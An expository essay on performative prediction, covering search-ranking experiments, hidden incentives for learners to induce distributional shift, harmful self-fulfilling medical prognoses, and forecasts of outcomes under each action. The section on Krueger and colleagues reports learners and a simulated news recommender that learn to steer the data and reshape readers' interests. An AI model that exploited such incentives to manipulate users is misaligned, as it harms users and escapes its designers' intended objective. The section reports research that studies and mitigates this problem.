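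The effects are large, and the Commission had reported a similar one for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom. But the participants, whom the researchers recruited personally, may not be typical users, and the Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. The experiment also measures a short-term response rather than a response to a lasting policy, as with the drivers who met randomly careful cars. If an engine demoted good results every day, people might learn to scroll further or switch to another engine. The researchers kept the changes small to avoid such reactions, because an earlier experiment on Bing had ended after a week when users reacted to the worse results. The clicks are good evidence that a ranking can steer people, but they do not show whether retraining would converge or how far a stable ranking is from an optimal one.

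### Learners that discover they can steer

A firm may steer people's behaviour without anyone choosing to. Krueger and colleagues call any change in the data that a learning algorithm's own behaviour causes *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the learner's performance. A present incentive is *revealed* if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn to exploit it, and *hidden* otherwise. Ordinary supervised training usually hides the incentive, because it treats the data as given.

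They built two small tests of when the incentive stays hidden. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared loss, but it makes the next round easier by removing the first number's variance.

In the second test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves.

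| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round, but a learner that always defects earns −½ per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The payoffs have the same structure as those in Newcomb's problem. The experimenters set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so cooperation showed that it was responding to an incentive they had meant to hide.

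Ordinary learners nearly always passed both tests. The experimenters then added *population-based training*, a common method that trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their training settings. Learners now often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, even though the loss and the reward had not changed. The selection step favoured learners that had made their own future easier. Similarly, a company that picks the forecaster with the best record may pick one that influences the outcomes it predicts.

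Some learners cooperated even when replacement happened after every round, which left no time for cooperating to bring a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues explain that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so tends to have a higher reward now, which is the evidential argument for taking one box. The same correlation explains why a standard value-based learner, trained without selection, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It mostly defected right after other defections, so it underestimated the reward for defecting.

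In a simulated news service, showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. It caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only above about 60 per cent accuracy. Weaker learners apparently could not exploit the incentive to change readers.

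The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any steering it does. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but did not work well in the news service. Hudson's later experiments also produced a model that learned to influence a simulated user, though the training process deliberately took the influence into account. Both sets of experiments used simulations designed to allow influence, so they show which training methods exploit it, but not how much real recommenders do.

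### Accurate because they do harm

Doctors sometimes use a prognosis to decide who should not have a burdensome treatment. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical case where this goes wrong. A hospital has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. It uses a model to predict how long each patient will live, and decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

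Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common among the patients, six-month survival rates are as in the table, and the hospital treats patients whose forecast is above 50 per cent.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Model's forecast | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

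Overall survival falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but the model appears to improve. A common measure of a prognostic model is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. That chance rises from 60 to 71 per cent because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the groups.

Checking the forecasts themselves would show a problem, since the model forecast 40 per cent survival for the first group and only 20 per cent survived. If the hospital reacts by retraining the model, the new forecast is 20 per cent. These patients still get no radiotherapy, 20 per cent survive, and the check no longer shows a problem. The new forecast is accurate, and it is the only forecast for this group that is stable or honest. It is also performatively optimal, with an expected squared loss of 0.16. Any forecast above 50 per cent would get the patients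 treated and double their survival rate, but its loss would be more than 0.25.

All these standards miss the harm because they score forecasts against the outcomes that followed, not by whether those outcomes were good. Optimality does compare the outcomes of different forecasts, but only by how easy those outcomes are to predict.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a rise in the ranking measure can accompany harm or benefit, depending on whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. If the hospital used to treat no one and starts treating high-risk patients successfully, the measure falls because those patients no longer do so much worse than the rest. They also show that if the forecasts match outcomes both before and after deployment, the model changed no outcomes and was useless for deciding on treatment. One should therefore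 expect a useful model to lose some accuracy.

The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and an old policy that treated everyone or no one. In the numerical experiments, some models harmed patients even as their rankings improved, and this happened at ordinary treatment effects. The experiments show that such harm is plausible, but not how often it happens. A hospital could detect it by comparing patients' survival with and without the model, ideally in a randomized trial.

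### Forecasting the outcome of each action

Zezulka and Genin trace the problem to what the model is built to predict. "This worker is at high risk of long-term unemployment" can mean that the worker will probably stay unemployed unless someone helps, or that help would make no difference. Caseworkers will offer training only if they read it the first way. Zezulka and Genin propose forecasting the outcome under each available action. For the cancer patients, the forecasts would be 40 per cent survival with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without.

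Their main medical example comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, in which a history of asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the study's model to send low-risk patients home would have endangered asthmatics.

Making the forecast accurate doesn't solve this. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25 per cent without it, and that doctors admit a share of them equal to five times the forecast risk of death, up to 100 per cent. The only accurate forecast is 12.5 per cent, which leads doctors to admit 62.5 per cent of the asthmatics, and 12.5 per cent of all the asthmatics die. As Zezulka and Genin put it, an accurate forecast has to leave the doctors unsure enough to produce middling results. A forecast of 20 per cent would get everyone admitted and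 cut deaths to 5 per cent. It also has the lowest squared loss, so the optimal forecast saves lives here, although it led to more deaths among the cancer patients. Giving doctors both forecasts, 5 per cent with intensive care and 25 per cent without, would be accurate whatever they do and would help them decide whom to admit.

Zezulka and Genin want forecasts to help people with different values argue about policy, as well as to help one person decide. In their example, some officials want to give training places to people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think training is wasted on those at high risk. Others want to help those at highest risk first. Risk forecasts alone can't settle this. In an earlier analysis of Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that the most effective programmes tended to help high-risk workers more, although caseworkers had been less likely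 to assign those workers to them. Helping high-risk workers first narrowed the gender gap without raising long-term unemployment overall, so the two sides had less to disagree about than they thought. A system that only recommends the best action for a fixed goal would not have shown this.

The first difficulty is estimation, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other action. If the hospital had admitted every asthmatic, it could not have learned the 25 per cent from its records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that the effect of a forecast itself can be just as hard to estimate, because people with the same features usually get the same forecast. A bank can randomize to get around this, but a hospital can't send asthmatics home at random to improve its estimates.

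Forecasts for each action also fail if people respond to the forecast in other ways, as Boeken and colleagues' condition implies. Zezulka and Genin limit their proposal to cases where a forecast about an individual affects that individual's outcome. Even then, an estimate of how training affects one worker might not hold if thousands of others took the same course and applied for the same jobs.

The proposal also relies on the decision-maker wanting what is good for the people affected. A doctor who learns that intensive care prevents deaths will probably use it. But a platform that learns how each sequence of videos would change a viewer's tastes could use that knowledge to narrow them. Whether it does depends on its goals and on how easily the viewer can leave.
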